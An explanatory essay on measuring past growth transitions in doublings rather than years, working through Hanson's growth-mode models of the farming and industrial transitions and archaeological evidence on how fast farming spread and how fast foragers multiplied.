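# Measuring changes in economic growth in doublings rather than years

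## What does it mean to measure a transition in doublings?

World economic growth has sped up markedly at least twice in the last 10,000 years, once with farming and once with industry, as the economist David Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Some economists and AI researchers think artificial intelligence could bring a third speed-up, and they study the earlier two partly to guess how long it would take.

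The switch to farming took a few thousand years and the switch to industry a few hundred. Whether that is fast or slow depends on how quickly the economy was growing. Three hundred years is a short time for an economy that takes 900 years to double in size, but a very long time for one that doubles every 20. People who compare these transitions therefore often measure their length by how many times the economy doubled, or would have doubled, in that time, rather than in years. An economy has one doubling time before a transition, another after it, and a changing one in between, so there are several ways to count doublings, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same transition.

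### Doubling times

An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. The amount added gets larger each year because the percentage applies to a larger base, but the doubling time stays the same. An economy that doubles every 20 years is four times its original size after 40 years, eight times after 60, and about a thousand times after 200.

The doubling time follows from the growth rate:

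doubling time = ln 2 / g

Here g is the yearly growth rate written as a fraction, and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.693. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.1% for the year, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Dividing 0.693 by 0.031 gives a doubling time of about 22 years. The rule is exact for growth that compounds continuously; if growth compounds once a year, the doubling time is nearer 23 years. The world economy grew 3.5% in 2025, and at that rate it would double in just under 20 years. A difference of 0.4 percentage points therefore changes the doubling time by two or three years, so "about 20 years" is as precise as an estimate for the present should be.

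A 32-fold increase is five doublings, since 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The number of doublings can also be a fraction. An 8% increase is about a ninth of a doubling, since nine such increases in a row roughly double the quantity.

### World product

The quantity that doubles is world product, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. For recent decades this is world GDP. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) has a series that starts in the year 1 and is adjusted for inflation and for differences in living costs.

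Including the start of farming means going back much further, to a time before anyone kept economic accounts. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present*, J. Bradford De Long (1998) estimated world output by multiplying estimates of population by estimates of income per person. For the years since 1820, he used income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. For earlier dates, he relied on evidence from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War that population grew faster when average income was higher. Because population grew very slowly in the distant past, he inferred that incomes must have been very low.

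In De Long's preferred series, income per person stays between $89 and $143 a year in 1990 prices at every date from one million BC to 1500, while population grows from about 125,000 to 425 million. Changes in world product in early periods therefore mostly reflect changes in population. An economic argument for accepting this is that, while most people lived near subsistence, better ways of producing food led mainly to more people and made them richer only briefly or slightly, so population was a fair guide to what the economy could produce.

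### Growth modes

No single growth rate fits the whole record, as the research group AI Impacts points out in *Historical economic growth trends*. One response is to divide the record into growth modes, which are long periods in which world product grows at a roughly constant rate. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) did this in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* by fitting a mathematical model to a version of De Long's series. His modes are hunting (called foraging from here on), farming and industry.

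On this view, most inventions, even famous ones, help the economy keep growing at its existing rate rather than start a new mode. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a popular 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson notes that world growth stayed fairly steady between 1950 and 2003 even though technology changed a great deal, and that the effect of any particular technology is hard to see in the figures. A new mode begins only when a faster-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to determine the overall growth rate.

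The doubling times are about 230,000 years for foraging, 900 for farming and 15 to 20 for industry. A reader can roughly reproduce them by hand.

For foraging, Hanson starts with about 10,000 early humans some two million years ago and ends with about four million people just before farming began. That 400-fold increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. For farming, De Long's preferred series rises from $0.51 billion in 5000 BC to $58.67 billion in 1500. That 115-fold increase is just under seven doublings in 6,500 years, or one about every 950 years. Hanson's fitted doubling times are slightly shorter, at 860 or 909 years depending on the version of the model.

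For industry, the same series grows tenfold between 1950 and 2000, or one doubling every 15 years. That rate partly reflects an allowance De Long made for new kinds of goods, because a person today can buy many things that no amount of money could have bought in 1800. De Long also published a series without the allowance, which doubles about every 18 years over the same period. In Roodman's figures, world product doubles between 2000 and 2019, so the estimates range from about 15 to 19 years.

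"Roughly constant" allows for a lot of variation. In De Long's preferred series, world product fell by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300, well inside the farming mode, and the 900-year doubling time is an average over many such rises and falls. It is also debatable whether the modes are real features of history or a convenient way to divide up a smoother process. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a blog post by Holden Karnofsky, compares the idea of distinct modes with that of one continuous acceleration and allows that better data might show a mix. The doubling times are still useful as rough averages on either view.

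### Why years are a poor unit

The table takes the rounded doubling times, with 20 years for industry, and works out what a single century amounts to in each mode.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Doublings in a century | Total growth in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 0.0004 | 0.03% |
| Farming | 900 years | 0.08% | 0.11 | 8% |
| Industry | 20 years | 3.5% | 5 | 32-fold |

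Two transitions that each took a century may have been very different as economic events. In the farming mode, a century was a ninth of a doubling, so world product grew by about 8%, a change that a few bad harvests could hide. In an economy that doubles every 20 years, a century holds five doublings, and output ends up 32 times as large.

Foraging lasted about two million years, farming several thousand, and industry has so far lasted a few centuries at most. Measured in doublings, though, the three modes are close to the same length. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson counts nine doublings for foraging, seven for farming and ten so far for industry.

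### Three counts for one transition

Counting the doublings in a transition requires a start and an end, which we have to choose because growth drifts from one rate to another over time. One workable convention is a transition window that opens when growth has moved 10% of the way from the old mode's rate to the new mode's rate and closes when it has moved 90% of the way. The old mode is the growth mode before the transition, and the new mode is the one after it.

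An invented economy has doubled every 1,000 years for as long as anyone can tell. Its growth rate then rises in a straight line over a 200-year transition window, after which the economy doubles every 20 years.

The old-mode count is the length of the window divided by the old mode's doubling time. For the invented economy, that is 200 years divided by 1,000 years, or 0.2. Without the change, the economy would have grown by only about 15% in those two centuries, so the transition seems abrupt by the standards of the people who lived before it.

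The new-mode count is the same 200 years divided by the new mode's doubling time of 20 years, which is 10. To people born long after the change, who think of 20 years as the normal time for an economy to double, the transition looks slow because it lasted ten doubling times.

The output count is the number of times world product actually doubled during the window. The economy grows at 0.001 doublings a year in the old mode and 0.05 in the new one. Since the growth rate rises in a straight line from one to the other, it averages 0.0255 doublings a year. Over the 200-year window, that comes to 5.1 doublings, so the economy is about 34 times as large at the end as at the start.

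The same two centuries therefore come to 0.2, 5.1 or 10 doublings. Each number measures something different, so we can't use arithmetic to decide which is right.

The old-mode count measures how sudden the change was relative to the old economy's pace. It is useful for judging how wrong a forecaster would have been to project the old trend forward, or how little ordinary growth separated the old world from the new. Its weakness is that almost any change looks sudden if the old mode was slow enough. With a doubling time of 230,000 years, a change that took 20,000 years would count as less than a tenth of a doubling.

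The output count measures how much the economy grew during the transition. An output count of five means that the economy doubled five times, with growth speeding up throughout, before it came close to its new growth rate. People living through the later doublings could learn from the earlier ones. An output count well below one would mean something much more like a jump, in which the economy reached its new growth rate before it had become much larger.

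The new-mode count has a narrower use, which is to measure how slow the transition looks in hindsight. People in an industrial economy can find nothing abrupt in a change that took two centuries, partly because they judge it by their own economy's doubling time rather than the earlier economy's.

Only the output count depends on the path growth takes within the window. The old-mode and new-mode counts are the same stretch of years in two different units, and the new-mode count is always larger by the speed-up factor, the old doubling time divided by the new one, which is 50 in the invented economy. Suppose that growth in the invented economy had stayed at its starting level for the first 150 years of the window and made the whole climb in the last 50. The old-mode count would still be 0.2 and the new-mode count would still be 10, but world product would have doubled only 2.2 times, multiplying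 by about four and a half instead of 34.

When growth speeds up greatly, the old-mode count and the output count are likely to conflict. In the straight-line climb, the average pace is 0.0255 doublings a year, so output takes about 39 years to double. A transition lasting between 39 and 1,000 years would therefore include at least one full doubling of output but end within one doubling time of the old economy. Two people could agree on every date and figure for such a transition, yet one could call it abrupt based on the old-mode count while the other called it gradual based on the output count.

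Descriptions of the real transitions have differed in much the same way. Hanson, writing in IEEE Spectrum, calls them abrupt because each took "much less time than it had taken the previous regime to double". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from another version of De Long's estimates in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth* and calls the change gradual, because he measures time in doublings of output.

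## What did Hanson's model find about the two transitions?

Hanson called the transitions abrupt in 2008, some years after he had fitted a model to the growth record. His paper on that model does not give the lengths of the transitions, but we can calculate them from its parameters, in both years and doublings. By this calculation, both transitions took less than one doubling time of the old economy. The farming transition took a tiny fraction of that time, while the industrial transition took a third to a half of it. World product doubled at least six times during the industrial transition. Hanson and Christiano can therefore both cite the model in support of their views.

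### The data

The May 2000 version of the paper uses 54 estimates of world product, from two million BC to 2000. Hanson started with De Long's preferred series but replaced its population figures for the time before 10,000 BC, which came from a single source that was then forty years old. He used two newer estimates, based partly on genetic evidence, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC.

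Together with De Long's figure of four million people in 10,000 BC, that makes three data points for nearly the whole foraging era. They are at least consistent with steady growth, since the population doubled on average every 220,000 years in the first interval and every 250,000 years in the second.

The dates in De Long's table are concentrated near the present, with thirteen from 10,000 BC up to the year 1 and fifteen after 1900. The model therefore has much more data for industry than for farming.

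Hanson chose the parameters that minimized the squared differences between the model and the data, both measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a 10% error counts the same in 3000 BC as in 2000. On an ordinary scale, recent decades would dominate the fit because their output is so much larger.

### Two ways of combining growth modes

Hanson's simpler version adds several quantities, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. A faster-growing term starts out negligible and eventually makes up nearly all of the total. The best fit has four terms.

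| Term | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up over the term before | Doublings of world product it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | – | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267-fold | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | more than 6.3 |

Hanson could not match the unnamed term to any recognisable kind of economy. He thought it was there only because growth sped up more slowly after 1700 than a plain sum of farming and industry would allow, but the fit became visibly much worse when he left it out.

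His second version deals with this directly. It has three terms and combines them with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For an old part x and a new part y, the total is

Y = (x^p + y^p)^(1/p)

The power p is the sharpness parameter. If p is 1, the formula is an ordinary sum. If p is very large, the total is the larger of the two parts, so the economy switches to the faster growth rate as soon as the new part overtakes the old one. As p approaches zero, the formula behaves more like multiplication, and the switch becomes very slow. Hanson estimated a separate p for each transition from the data.

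| Mode | Doubling time | Largest term from | Speed-up factor (r) | Doublings of world product it added | Sharpness parameter (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

The last row looks odd, since the world economy has never doubled every 6.3 years. In this version, the industrial transition only reached its midpoint in 2020, so the economy is still speeding up, and the doubling time of 15 to 20 years that we think of as normal is temporary.

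Hanson revised the paper again in October 2000. The abstract of that version keeps both models and the finding that the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming. The doubling times also barely changed. Hanson's essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) gives them as about 225,000 years for foraging, 900 for farming and six for industry.

### What the parts stand for

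Economists read a high p as a sign that two things substitute for each other and a low p as a sign that each makes the other more productive. Hanson thought both readings made sense for the two transitions. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming displaced foraging. But better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often improved farming.

The old and new parts in the model cannot be sectors of an economy whose outputs add up to the total. If both parts are 100, the total is 133 with farming's p of 2.4 but about 160,000 with industry's p of 0.094. Hanson saw a related problem in the 2020 date, which makes sense only if much of what we would call modern industry counts as part of the "old" economy.

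Hanson tentatively suggested that the new part might be organised science, specifically the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product was doubling about once a century, and the number of American engineers has doubled every 10 years. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledged, because many things must have doubled every 6 to 15 years.

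Roodman also finds it strange that the model assumes the growth behind every later revolution was already under way two million years ago, in amounts too small to measure. If the farming part is traced back from 4856 BC, halving every 909 years, by about 25,000 BC it is too small to feed one person. The formula is a reasonable way to describe the shape of a transition, but it does not explain how one starts.

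### How good is the fit?

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the four-term sum, 1.7% for the CES version and 10% for a simple hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate rises steadily with the size of the economy. These percentages must refer to the logarithm of world product rather than world product itself. World product fell by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300, when steady farming growth would have raised it by a sixth, and no smooth curve could stay within 2% of the actual figures through that fall.

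Hanson preferred the CES version, which has the same number of free parameters as the other version and a total squared error 8.5% smaller. In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman objects that Hanson, like almost everyone else who has fitted curves to these data, never systematically addresses how to measure the quality of a fit. Doing so requires specifying how the errors arise. Each error here clearly depends on the last, although statisticians often assume independence. Hanson himself traces most of the errors to swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so if the curve is too high in one century, it will probably be too high in the next. The 54 points therefore carry less information than 54 independent ones would, and a difference of 8.5% could easily be luck.

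It is safer to work out the length of each transition in both versions and see which results survive.

### From a fitted curve to a length

In the CES version, one can take the transitions one at a time. Let the old part x grow at the rate a and the new part y at the faster rate b. Differentiating the logarithm of Y gives its growth rate, which is a weighted average of the two:

growth rate of Y = a + (b − a)s, where s = y^p / (x^p + y^p)

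The weight s rises from near zero, when the economy grows at the old rate, to near one, when it grows at the new rate. The transition window runs from s = 0.1 to s = 0.9.

To find the time between those two moments, compare the new mode's weight with the old mode's:

s / (1 − s) = (y / x)^p

The new part pulls away from the old one at the rate b − a, so the right-hand side grows exponentially at the rate p(b − a). This means that s follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that also describes how a rumour or an infection spreads through a population. At the 10% mark the ratio of the weights is 1 to 9, and at the 90% mark it is 9 to 1. It has to grow 81-fold in between, which takes

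length of window = ln 81 / (p(b − a))

The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39. For farming, a is 0.0000031 and b is 0.00076, so b − a is also about 0.00076. Multiplying that by p, which is 2.4, gives 0.00182, and dividing 4.39 by 0.00182 gives about 2,400 years.

To get the old-mode count, divide the length by the old doubling time, which is ln 2 / a. Since b is r times a, this simplifies to

old-mode count = 6.34 / (p(r − 1))

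The output count needs the average growth rate during the window. A logistic curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, so the average is exactly halfway between a and b. Multiplying that average by the length of the window and dividing by ln 2 gives

output count = (3.17 / p) × (r + 1) / (r − 1)

When r is large, the last fraction is almost exactly 1, so the output count is about 3.17 / p. The speed-up factor therefore greatly affects the old-mode count but barely affects the output count, which depends almost entirely on sharpness.

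### The length of each transition

The table puts Hanson's parameters into these formulas. The figures are calculations from his results and do not appear in his paper.

| Transition | Version | Transition window | Years | Old-mode count | Output count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | CES | 6060 BC to 3650 BC | 2,400 | 0.011 | 1.3 |
| Farming | Four-term sum | 7440 BC to 1960 BC | 5,500 | 0.024 | 3.2 |
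| Industry | CES | 1806 to 2234 | 430 | 0.47 | 34 |
| Industry | Four-term sum | 1696 to 1961 | 265 | 0.31 | 6.3 |

The last row uses a different method because growth in the four-term sum speeds up in two overlapping steps, first to the unnamed term's rate and then to industry's. The row's dates mark when the growth rate of the whole sum has moved 10% and 90% of the way from farming's rate to industry's. Treating the steps as separate transitions, and measuring from the start of the first to the end of the second, gives about 1530 to 1970, or half an old doubling.

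In both versions of Hanson's model, the industrial transition took far fewer years than the farming transition. But the farming transition was sharper, whether measured against the doubling time of the previous economy or by how much output grew during the transition. In the CES version, it took about a hundredth of a foraging doubling time, and world product grew only about two and a half times before growth nearly reached the farming rate. The industrial transition took between a third and a half of a farming doubling time, and the economy grew at least 80-fold.

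The old-mode count for industry is fairly stable, at 0.31 or 0.47 depending on the version. The output count varies far more, with two curves that fit the historical data about equally well giving 6.3 and 34, mostly because the CES window extends more than two centuries into the future. Half of that window's years come before 2020, but only about 9 of its 34 doublings do, because growth is faster in the second half.

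Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that each switch "was completed in much less time" than the old economy took to double. That understates how fast the switch to farming was. The switch to industry took a third or a half of the old doubling time, so "much less" is generous, and "completed" is accurate only for the four-term sum. In the 2004 essay, Hanson wrote that the industrial transition was not over yet. In the talk *The Age of Em*, Hanson said more carefully that the transitions took less than the previous doubling time, which both versions of the model support.

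Starting the window at the 10% mark also makes the transitions look a little more abrupt. When industry's window opens in the CES version, the economy is already growing at about 1.2% a year, 15 times as fast as under farming. A historian would probably say that a good deal had happened by then. If the window opens instead when growth has doubled from its farming rate, it starts around 1540 and lasts about 700 years, or 0.77 of a farming doubling. The same change makes the farming transition about 4,200 years long, which is still only 0.019 of a foraging doubling. Both transitions still take less than one doubling of the earlier economy, but the industrial one now looks only slightly abrupt.

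### How much of the result the model builds in

In this model, a count of less than one old-mode doubling follows almost automatically from the size of the speed-up, so it is less of a discovery about history than it sounds.

Dividing one formula by the other shows why:

old-mode count = output count × 2 / (r + 1)

For industry, the speed-up factor r is 144, so the old-mode count is the output count divided by about 73. World product would therefore have had to double 73 times during the transition for it to last even one farming doubling. By Hanson's figures, world product has doubled about 26 times since two million BC. The transition to farming had a larger speed-up factor, so it would have needed 124 doublings of world product to last one doubling of the old mode.

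In the plain sum of exponentials, where p is fixed at 1, a single switch has an old-mode count below one whenever the new mode is more than about 7.3 times as fast as the old one. Any such sum fitted to a record containing a hundredfold speed-up would therefore produce transitions that are "abrupt" in this sense. The CES version could have given a different answer, but only if industry's p had been below 0.044, less than half its fitted value.

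These points don't make the count false, but once we know that growth became more than a hundred times faster, we learn very little more from the old-mode count being below one.

In the CES version, the old-mode count for industry is 44 times that for farming. Most of this gap comes from a difference in sharpness rather than from the speed-up, since farming's p is about 25 times industry's. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how well we can estimate farming's p from the data.

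The data don't pin down the farming transition very well. De Long's table has only two dates inside the CES version's farming window, 5000 BC and 4000 BC. He also notes that most long-run population estimates are close together, but one puts the population around 5000 BC at about eight times the others. An eightfold difference is three doublings, more than output went through in the whole farming transition. If that estimate were right, the fitted curve would have to change shape where its sharpness matters most.

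Hanson has not held to the fitted figure of 2,400 years for the switch to farming. In his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*, he proposes that the two transitions were about equally smooth, with growth speeding up from around 100,000 to around 5,000 years ago for farming and from 1600 to 1900 for industry. Those periods are 95,000 and 300 years long, or 0.42 and 0.33 old doublings. He offers this as a hypothesis and cites archaeological finds of early spears and settlements in its favour. With industry's p and farming's speed-up factor, the formula gives a farming window of about 62,000 years, which is also far longer than 2,400.

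Overcoming Bias and the fitted model both put the transition to farming at less than half a foraging doubling, which makes it abrupt in Hanson's sense. They differ on whether it was more abrupt than the transition to industry, and a curve with two points in the critical interval is not strong evidence on that.

### Growth since 2000

The two versions also differ on whether the industrial transition is over, and both can now be compared with newer data. In the four-term sum, the growth rate had nearly levelled off by about 1960. In the CES version, the growth rate in 2020 is about 5.5% a year, halfway between the farming rate and the final industrial rate of 11%, and it is still rising.

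On the fitted curve, world product would have grown 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. In Roodman's figures it doubled, growing about 3.7% a year. The International Monetary Fund puts growth at 3.5% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026, still below the curve's rate of about 5.7%.

Some of this gap arises because the figures measure different things. Hanson's data include De Long's allowance for new kinds of goods, which multiplies income per person by four between 1800 and 2000 and so adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Adding the same amount to growth after 2000 turns the doubling into a 2.3-fold increase, which is still clearly below 2.7 but close to the 2.4 that the four-term sum implies.

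Hanson had run a similar test, using only the data up to 1900 to predict growth over the following century. World product grew 37-fold between 1900 and 2000. The four-term sum predicted a 35-fold increase and the CES version a 22-fold one. The four-term sum has therefore done better in both tests, although it contains the unexplained term and Hanson liked it less. His test was not entirely blind, since he chose the two forms knowing how the twentieth century had gone, but he could not have known how the economy would grow after 2000 when he fitted them.

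Fitted to the data up to 1900, the CES version put the midpoint of the industrial transition in about 2060 and underestimated growth in the twentieth century. Fitted to the data up to 2000, it put the midpoint in 2020 and has overestimated growth since then. Hanson concluded from the 1900 test that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates, because the final industrial doubling time barely changed, from 6.4 years to 6.3. That agreement shows that the estimate is stable when more data are added, but not that the world economy is heading for such a rate, which it has never come near.

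Hanson's fitted CES curve misses a slowdown in the data he used. In De Long's preferred series, world product growth fell from 5.7% a year in the 1960s to 4.0% a year in the 1990s, while the curve has growth rising from about 4.0% to about 4.8% between the same decades. The curve still fits the postwar figures well on average because it passes through the middle of them.

This matters most for the count of 34 output doublings. The curve matches the record well up to 2020, with world product doubling about nine times since the early nineteenth century in both. The other 25 doublings depend on growth rising steadily to nearly 10% a year by 2234, and so far it has not been rising.

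## How many doublings did the farming transition take?

Hanson's fitted curve puts the farming transition at about 2,400 years, or a hundredth of the foragers' doubling time, but only two of his data points fall within that period. Archaeologists have other evidence on the transition's length, from crop remains and skeletons, and on how fast forager populations grew before it, from radiocarbon dates. The length is uncertain by a factor of about seven, and the foragers' doubling time by a factor of more than a hundred.

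### How long farming took to arrive

When the ear of a wild cereal ripens, it shatters and scatters its seeds, leaving a smooth scar on each piece. The ear of a domesticated cereal stays whole until someone threshes it, which leaves a rough scar. Plants that don't shed their seeds hardly spread unless people sow them, so archaeologists can date domestication by counting smooth and rough scars at sites of different ages.

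Fuller, Denham and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication revealed by an expanding archaeological record* that the main cereals of Asia took at least 2,000 to 2,500 years to shift to non-shattering ears. Later work in Jordan fits that pace. Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) found in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication* that barley and emmer, an early wheat, at the site of el-Hemmeh were still wild between about 9400 and 8700 BC and were domesticated by 7500 to 7000 BC.

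Some researchers think domestication was much faster. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, note that emmer carries two versions of the gene that makes the ear shatter. If a mutation disables only one of them, the top of the ear breaks up and the bottom holds, so a single plant can leave both kinds of scar. The mix also depends on whether people harvested early or late. A site with half rough scars therefore need not have been halfway through domestication. They also cite an older estimate by Hillman and Davies that farmers could have domesticated einkorn, another early wheat, in 20 to 200 years.

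This weakens the evidence from wheat more than the evidence from barley, because a single mutation can be enough to stop a barley ear from shattering. Barley at el-Hemmeh changed between the same two periods as emmer, but those periods are more than a thousand years apart, so the finds can't show how quickly it changed.

Even a fast genetic change would not have meant a fast economic one, because people often grew crops for thousands of years before depending on them. The table gives dates from Whitlam and colleagues for southwest Asia and from Fuller and colleagues for the other regions.

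| Region and crops | Early cultivation | Later milestone | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest Asia: wheat, barley | 9700–8700 BC | Non-shattering cereals dominant, 7500–6300 BC | 1,200–3,400 |
| Northern China: millet | by 6000 BC | Settled farming villages, by 4500 BC | about 1,500 |
| New Guinea: bananas, taro, yams | 5000–4400 BC | Dependence on farming, 3000–1500 BC | 1,400–3,500 |
| Eastern North America: seed crops | about 3000 BC | Shift from wild nuts to crops, after about AD 1 | about 3,000 |
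| Mesoamerica: maize | by 6700 BC | Settled villages, about 1700 BC | about 5,000 |

Population growth also sometimes sped up before people domesticated crops. According to Archaeology's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016), the number of people in eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept rising quickly until 5,200 years ago, shortly before anyone there domesticated a plant. The date of the first crops is therefore only a rough guide to when growth changed.

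Cemeteries provide more direct evidence, because a population with a high birth rate buries a larger share of young people. Bocquet-Appel (2008), in *Explaining the Neolithic Demographic Transition*, compared 133 cemeteries across the northern hemisphere, dating each relative to the start of the local transition. He estimated that the birth rate rose from about 40 to 53 per 1,000 people a year over roughly 1,000 years. In the Levant, where people invented farming rather than adopting it, the rise took about 3,000 years. Mongabay's *New evidence shows abrupt worldwide increase in birth rate during Neolithic period* (2006) reports his shorter estimate for Europe, where the share of immature skeletons rose by 20 to 30 percent in 500 to 700 years.

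Skeletons can be used to estimate the birth rate but not the death rate, so they don't show how fast the population grew. If the death rate had stayed at the foragers' level while births climbed steadily from 40 to 53 per 1,000, the population would have grown about 600-fold in that millennium. Bocquet-Appel therefore infers that the death rate rose almost as much as the birth rate, because disease spread in crowded villages. He assumes net growth of about 0.2% a year, typical of pre-industrial populations, which doubles a population in 350 years.

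These are all local changes. World growth is an average over regions that took up farming at very different times, so the transition must have taken longer worldwide than in a typical valley. The ArchaeoGLOBE Project (2019), in *Archaeological assessment reveals Earth's early transformation through land use*, asked 255 archaeologists how people used land in 146 regions at ten dates. Ten thousand years ago, farming existed only in parts of southwest Asia. By 6,000 years ago, 42% of the regions had at least a little shifting cultivation, in which farmers move to new plots as the soil loses fertility. By 3,000 years ago, it was common, covering more than 1% of the land, in 75 of the 146 regions.

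On that evidence, the spread took about 7,000 years. But the survey counts regions rather than people, and the regions where farming started early came to hold a large share of the world's population. A window weighted by population would be shorter, perhaps by thousands of years. Reasonable values run from about 2,500 to 7,000 years, with 1,000 years as a figure for a single region. Hanson's 2,400 years is near the bottom of that range, but his window, from about 6000 to 3600 BC, starts well after southwest Asia's first crops.

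### How fast were foragers multiplying?

Hanson's doubling time of about 230,000 years is an average over nearly two million years. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, studied a much shorter and more recent period and got a very different result.

Researchers estimated past population from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado, on the assumption that more people leave behind more charcoal, bone and other datable material. Each date is a spread of possible years, so they added up the spreads to get a curve of relative population over time. They then corrected for older material being more likely to have decayed or washed away. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is close to a straight line from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago, which indicates steady exponential growth.

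The slope is 0.041% ± 0.003% a year, or one doubling every 1,700 years. Without the correction for lost material, it would be 0.053%, or one every 1,300 years. The people of Wyoming and Colorado were foragers throughout, but societies in Europe that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate. Zahid and colleagues therefore concluded that farming had not raised long-run population growth.

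If Zahid and colleagues are right, there is no farming transition in growth to measure. But an average over several thousand years can hide a boom. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared European cemeteries with radiocarbon dates, and both showed faster growth after farming arrived. In the central Mediterranean, according to *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, activity began to rise about 8,100 years ago, peaked about 7,500 years ago and then declined for a thousand years. A straight line through such a rise and fall would have a gentle slope. Zahid and colleagues accept that a rise in births could have sped up growth until deaths caught up.

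The forager rate also can't be extended very far back. Zahid and colleagues note that a population that grew 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800 would have had only a few people around 50,000 years ago. Over Hanson's two million years, a population doubling every 1,700 years would double nearly 1,200 times, instead of the eight or nine times his figures imply. The 1,700-year figure must describe an unusual period, when the ice age was ending, the climate was becoming warmer and more stable, and people had only recently settled the Americas.

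### Booms, crashes and limits

The slow average is just as odd, because populations of living foragers grow much faster than either figure. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, collected growth rates from anthropologists' censuses, ranging from 0.26% a year among the Dobe !Kung of southern Africa to 2% among the Ache of Paraguay. Those rates give doubling times of about 270 and 35 years. At 1 to 3% a year, a band of 100 people would grow to billions in less than 2,000 years. Anthropologists call this mismatch between past and present growth rates the forager population paradox.

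Forager populations could grow quickly and then crash. Tallavaara and Jørgensen studied tax records of Sámi communities in northern Norway and Finland from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, when most of these people still lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. The number of taxpayers grew by 1 to 3% a year in good periods and then collapsed. Raiding parties in a war between Russia and Sweden caused one fall, between 1577 and 1590. Another, between 1645 and 1655, followed rapid growth and came with complaints of scarce game and hunger, so the population may have outgrown its food supply.

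Even infrequent crashes can cancel out a lot of growth. In *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul*, a simulation of how people settled the landmass that once joined Australia and New Guinea, each local population has a 14% chance per generation of a catastrophe that kills about half its members, or one halving every seven generations on average. If a generation lasts 28 years, the population must double every 200 years, growing by about 0.35% a year, just to stay the same size.

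Land can also feed only so many people at a given level of technology. In *The Invisible Cliff*, Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder (2014) modelled farmers settling a new habitat. In the model, the population grows at a constant rate while food is plentiful, sometimes for a long time. When food runs short, deaths rise and births fall, and growth soon stops. Foragers had lower limits, but a growing band would reach them in the same way.

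Limits also explain how average growth could stay so close to zero for so long. Zahid and colleagues calculate that growth of 0.04% a year requires about 4.11 births per woman, and that 4.15 births would double the growth rate. No population could hold its birth rate that steady by chance. Something had to reduce the population when it grew too large and let it recover when it fell too low.

A long-run doubling time therefore measures how quickly the limit rose as people moved into new lands, improved their tools or enjoyed a better climate. It is a poor measure of how fast people could multiply when they had room. The same is true of radiocarbon curves. Tallavaara and Jørgensen tested this by simulating a population that rose and fell every 50 to 100 years, drawing 5,000 artificial dates from it and building a curve in the usual way. The curve showed the average population level but none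 of the swings.

This supports the old-mode count, which is meant to compare the transition with the growth of the old economy's capacity. But that capacity may not have risen steadily for two million years. Zahid and colleagues cite genetic evidence that modern humans spent their first 100,000 years in Africa in small, isolated groups close to extinction, before spreading to other continents 60,000 to 80,000 years ago. If there were about 10,000 of them when they left and four million in 10,000 BC, their population would have doubled every 5,600 to 7,900 years, around thirty times as fast as Hanson's average. The starting population is a guess, but the example shows how much the estimated doubling time depends on when the old mode is taken to begin.

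### The old-mode count

The table divides each window by each forager doubling time. The middle column uses a doubling time of 7,000 years, which comes from the guess about the spread out of Africa.

| Transition window | Foragers double every 230,000 years | Every 7,000 years | Every 1,700 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years (births rise in one region) | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 2,500 years (cereals become domesticated) | 0.011 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
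| 7,000 years (farming spreads worldwide) | 0.03 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

With the window fixed at 2,500 years, the transition took anywhere from a hundredth of a doubling to one and a half, depending on the forager growth rate used. That is a 135-fold range, compared with only a sevenfold range from varying the window. Resolving the argument over how fast wheat evolved would therefore do little to settle how abrupt the transition was.

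If foragers already doubled every 1,700 years, as in the right-hand column, and farmers doubled every 900, the growth rate rose by a factor of less than two. The old-mode count in that column is above one mainly because there was hardly any transition. Anyone who thinks farming sped growth up a great deal has to reject the 1,700-year figure for the old mode and use one of the other two columns, where the count is one or less.

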